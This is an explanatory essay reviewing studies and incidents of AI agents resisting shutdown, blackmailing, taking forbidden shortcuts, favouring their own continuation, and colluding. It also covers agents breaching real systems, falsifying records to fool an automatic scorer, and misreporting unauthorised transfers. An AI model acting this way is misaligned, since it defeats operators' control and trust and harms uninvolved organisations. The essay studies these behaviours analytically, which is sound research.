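The researchers applied similar measures to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They gave the models multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would object to being disconnected. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. Sonnet 4 gave a different answer to one question about disconnection nearly every time.

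Across all the tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, though their accuracy was nearly the same. Telling models to think for longer had a much smaller effect, and for most of them it slightly reduced error-incoherence.

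Scale had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors. On the hardest ones, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

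Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They imagine a system that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What random errors say about hidden goals

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. The system in the last row of the heating table is almost perfect, but it counts as completely incoherent because all of its tiny error is random. A broken heater stuck at 35°C would count as completely coherent. A superintelligence that almost never made mistakes could therefore have very high error-incoherence and still be extremely good at achieving its goals.

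He also thinks the paper's summary emphasises the wrong results on scale, since larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. He points out that the small networks in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they could not find it, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of this and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for superintelligence. The researchers had measured only whether a model's errors are consistent from one attempt to the next, not how few errors it makes or whether its errors within a single attempt fit together. The revised paper replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence".

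The finding about long reasoning may also be explained by the questions rather than the models. *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a short line of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one could justify several, so longer attempts would vary more whichever model was answering. Another essay, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that it mixes at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and remedy.

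A bigger difficulty is that all the main measurements need questions with a right answer. Suppose an AI system would seize power if it were sure of succeeding. It would still have no reason not to try to answer a chemistry question correctly. If its occasional mistakes were entirely random, its error-incoherence would be 100%, but we could not infer anything about its plans from that score, only about its chemistry. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that needing a clear target limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

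They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Of all the ways a complicated system could behave over time, almost none optimise one fixed objective. RobertM replies, quoting Claude, that the same is true of producing grammatical English, yet language models do that very well. Turner made much the same objection to arguments that predict takeover by counting possible AI systems, but this counting argument supports the sceptics.

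Even a system with no single overall purpose could be dangerous. A commenter on RobertM's essay compares Google today with Google when it had fewer than ten employees. The small company was probably more coherent, with everyone working on the same thing, but today's company can do far more. Similarly, a person has more conflicting projects than an ant colony does, but can still destroy the colony to build on its site.

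Hägele and colleagues leave open the possibility that a model could consistently pursue a bad goal. They divide bias into two gaps, one between what a model does and what its training rewards, and the other between what its training rewards and what people intended. They worry that the second gap could become the main source of error as models become more capable, because greater ability reduces the other sources but does not correct a badly chosen objective. This agrees with the argument from Goodhart's law, and it means their work gives little support to the hope that incoherence will protect people from a competent system with the wrong objective.

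Random mistakes affect whether a system could carry out a long plan. If each step of a 100-step plan has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the plan, the plan succeeds only 37% of the time. If the system notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the plan succeeds 90% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance as theory predicts. They add that a system acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again, though it could compare several plans before acting on one.

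How much protection incoherence gives therefore depends on how well models catch their own mistakes. Developers have a strong reason to improve this, because customers want agents that can finish long jobs. The models in the study were among the best available in summer 2025, a year before AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and are now well behind. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appear in the newer studies of preferences, are also weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Results from any of these models are a poor guide to how reliably a model trained much more on long tasks would keep to a goal.

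## Do current models break rules or resist shutdown to reach a goal?

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it resisted in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models complied almost every time.

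This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which won't let anyone unplug it. But the researchers had asked the models both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites an analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda that attributes much of the resistance to this ambiguity. Similarly, if a night porter is told to lock up after the last guest leaves and also to go home at midnight, and he stays past midnight because there are still guests, he is probably trying to do his job.

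Palisade later told the models explicitly that complying with the shutdown came before everything else. According to Chin, resistance fell but did not disappear in most of the models, and xAI's Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time, so ambiguous instructions can't explain all of the resistance. Models also resisted more when told they would never run again. That could reflect a wish to survive, but it could also reflect the goal of finishing the problems, since a model that never runs again can't return to them.

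The ambiguity doesn't refute the argument for instrumental convergence either, because Bostrom never assumed that a system would value its own existence. A model that disables an off switch to finish a maths test is doing roughly what he predicted. The safety risk depends on where the goal comes from. If it comes from the prompt, it ends with the task, and an operator can often fix the problem with a better prompt. A goal the model carried from one task to the next would be much harder to remove.

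In Anthropic's best-known experiment of 2025, 16 models managed email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. But the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options, so the experiment is better evidence of what models can do without those options than of what they tend to do. Chin reports that Anthropic later cut the rate of blackmail in its test from 65% to 19% by training on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, and that recent Claude models score zero or close to it.

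### Seven office jobs with a shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues studied how often models break rules when they aren't forced to. They built seven tasks that a company might give an AI agent, each with an official way to do it and a tempting shortcut. In one, the agent has to keep a team's cloud services running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the services down or request an extension, and the shortcut is to take another team's credits without the required approval from the finance department. In another, the agent has to submit an analysis before the company retires the machine it is working on, and the shortcut is to tamper with the controls that will shut the machine down.

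Ten models did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The prompts never mentioned the shortcut, so a model had to discover it in the files and tools. A program then checked their state to determine whether the model had finished the job and whether it had used the shortcut.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they accounted for 66.3% of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. Three of the seven jobs produced 84.9% of the cases. The conditions made a large difference:

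| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with critical stakes and a threat to existence | 3 | 1.4% |
| Rule about the shortcut is vague | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
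| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

Some of the 86 cases broke no rule, because two of the conditions permitted the shortcut. In the five conditions that plainly forbade it, the rate was also 5.1%, but most of those cases came from runs where the official route was blocked. When the rule was clear and that route was open, models took the shortcut 2% of the time.

### Finishing the job or gaining power

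Models seem to have broken rules mainly to complete what someone had asked them to do. When taking another team's credits was the only way to finish the job, they took them 37 times, a rate 15.7 percentage points higher than in the basic condition, where they took them 4 times. When taking the credits was permitted but useless for the job, they did it once in 210 runs. A model that wanted resources for their own sake would have had a reason to take the credits then too, and its best opportunity to do so, because the rules allowed it.

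The transcripts support this reading. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had language models review all 86 cases, and they confirmed that in 83 the model had taken a shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official route first, and in 78 it linked the shortcut to its assignment in its own words. In one version of the budget job, the official measures left a shortfall of 500 credits. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

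Stressing the stakes made no difference, but the researchers did this only in runs where the official route worked, so a model could succeed without breaking any rule. These runs therefore don't show whether high stakes would matter when the official route is blocked.

In a follow-up, the researchers repeated the blocked version of the three worst jobs with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Each of three changes reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder of the policy, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report being stuck, which counted as completing the job. The samples are small, and the jobs were chosen because their earlier results were bad. Still, the effect of the reporting option fits a goal of completing the job better than a goal of acquiring credits, because filing a report would achieve only the first.

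The experiment is much weaker evidence about a model's motives. It recorded what models did, and a model might take a shortcut because it copies what people do in similar situations, without calculating that this will help. The jobs were also short, and none offered any lasting power. A system with a long-term plan to gain control would have little reason to risk discovery for 500 cloud credits. The results therefore support Thorstad's modest claim that power is useful for many goals, and a limited version of the claim that models will pursue it. They provide little evidence about whether a system would try to disempower everyone.

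Models may also have suspected they were being tested. The researchers found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly wrote this, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Some models also misdescribed their actions. Gemini 3 Flash called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", which would have misled a manager who relied on its report. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, since models also make false statements by mistake.

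Their paper also describes a study by Mia Hopman and colleagues, published in March 2026, which put models in realistic situations where they could preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Hopman and colleagues found low rates of scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a goal nobody had given the model. The rates were highly sensitive to short passages in the prompt that encouraged the model to act independently. These rates can't be compared directly with the 5.1%, because a model that openly took a shortcut could count towards the 5.1% but not as scheming. Both studies still suggest that dramatic test scenarios give an exaggerated picture of how models behave in ordinary work.

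### Siding with whichever system it plays

Models trained to deny wanting to survive might still favour their own survival when making decisions. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for this by checking whether a model's answer changed with its role. They told a model that it was an AI system already in use, gave it test scores for itself and a possible replacement, and asked whether to switch. They then gave the same model the same scores but told it that it was the replacement. The replacement's average score was always higher, by up to 5 percentage points.

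Either answer can be reasonable, because switching systems takes time and money. But a model that recommends against the switch in the role of the current system and for it in the role of the replacement can't be basing its answer on the scores alone. The researchers call the share of scenarios with this reversal the self-preservation rate. They measured it in 23 models over 1,000 scenarios.

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
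|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |

Thirteen of the 23 models voted for themselves in both roles more than 40% of the time. A model that answered at random would do so 25% of the time, but it would vote against itself in both roles just as often. That almost never happened, so random answering does not explain the bias. The bias was greatest when the replacement was less than 2 points better. Models warned of switching costs that nobody had mentioned when acting as the current system, but dismissed those costs when acting as the replacement. More reasoning reduced the bias, from 69.8% to 37.9% in one small OpenAI model.

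The models favour whichever system they are told they are, as the persona selection model would lead us to expect, so "self-preservation" may be the wrong name for this bias. The same neural network answers both times, and only the sentence identifying it as one system or the other changes. A network with a fixed wish to keep running would have no reason to switch sides between two fictional systems. The bias would still matter in practice if a company asked its AI system whether to replace it.

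Models may also act to protect other AI models from shutdown, as they did in a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026). The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a general reluctance to harm others from human data, or something like "AI solidarity". Either would be awkward for an operator, but neither follows from a model's need to stay on to finish its own task.

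### Entering real systems during tests

In 2026 several models did things much more serious than taking cloud credits. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a hacking exercise against a fictional target, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left it open. The prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits.

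In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To check whether this was a reasonable mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly identified only about 1% that way during the incident.

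The researchers then replayed the moment at which the model committed to the plan. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model's output stated this rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. Only an unmistakable statement that the system was real made it drop the plan every time, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

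In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence. A slight complication is that when researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to ask about possible harm, it admitted the possibility 27% of the time if they described its answer as a private note, and 13% otherwise.

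The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the organisers had arranged this, and it mostly held back in replays that made clear it had no permission. An internal research model stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, though it did so in only 5.5% of replays. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the exercise when its target became unreachable. The command for doing so didn't work, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run.

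These attempts to quit are evidence against both a drive for power and an absolute determination to finish. When researchers let the internal research model end the task without a penalty, it always quit within four steps of discovering that its original target was gone. As in the office jobs, models behaved worst when they had no legitimate way to succeed and no accepted way to stop.

Anthropic's finding about concealment covers only these four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported and the September assessment leaves out. In that incident, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

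The attack on Hugging Face in July looks worse. METR investigated it with help from a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given exercises that were impossible to solve. They attacked to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and continued even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignments.

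These agents tried to hide what they had done, unlike the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, so they worked on ways to falsify the records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Some agents also risked ruining their own chances by taking part in experiments to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done.

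According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI developers and wants companies to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones.

### What each view would have predicted

Some agents treated rules and other people's property as obstacles, as Bostrom and Omohundro would have predicted. Neither would have predicted an agent that keeps trying to quit, or GPT-5.5 leaving a job unfinished because finance hadn't approved a transfer. Their defenders can reply that today's models are too weak to be the optimisers in the argument, and that a clever system would behave well until it could win. That may be true, but then good behaviour in these tests can't count against their view, so bad behaviour shouldn't count heavily for it.

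Byrnes predicted more specifically that training on results makes models more callous. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic found that mild biased reasoning did not become more common as its models went through reinforcement learning, and that its newer models showed less of the severe kind. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after saying that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. But Anthropic had also been adding training meant to teach restraint, and Byrnes would expect deliberate precautions to help for a while.

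Another of Anthropic's experiments fits his prediction better. None of its production models attacked a simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. What developers reward can therefore greatly affect whether a model attacks a company, even when the reward has nothing to do with such attacks.

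Among the sceptics, Marks and colleagues can explain why models side with their assigned role, protect one another and make excuses, since people do these things too. Their theory is less useful for predicting when a normally decent character will break into a company. Drexler warned that similar AI systems would find it easier to conspire, and the Hugging Face attack supports this. But he also hoped that small, bounded tasks would keep systems from seeking outside resources. The agents in these incidents each had one exercise and limited time, and they still went after systems belonging to people unconnected with the exercise.

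Goodhart's law best explains the Hugging Face attack. The agents' score was meant to measure a skill, but hundreds of them worked on raising the score without demonstrating that skill. The score also left out Hugging Face's interests, so it gave the agents no reason to leave the company alone. This is some evidence that optimising hard for an objective harms whatever the objective omits, though the agents were not trying to decide how anyone should live.

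GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used the forbidden shortcut in an office job with a blocked route. Those who think an optimiser can leave others free would cite this restraint, which Microsoft's draft code calls for. But restraint can depend on how recently a model was reminded of its limits. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder had just arrived, but only 40% of the time if it had come three steps earlier.

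Restraint can also make a model less commercially attractive. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for accepting failure, and another version without them. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.
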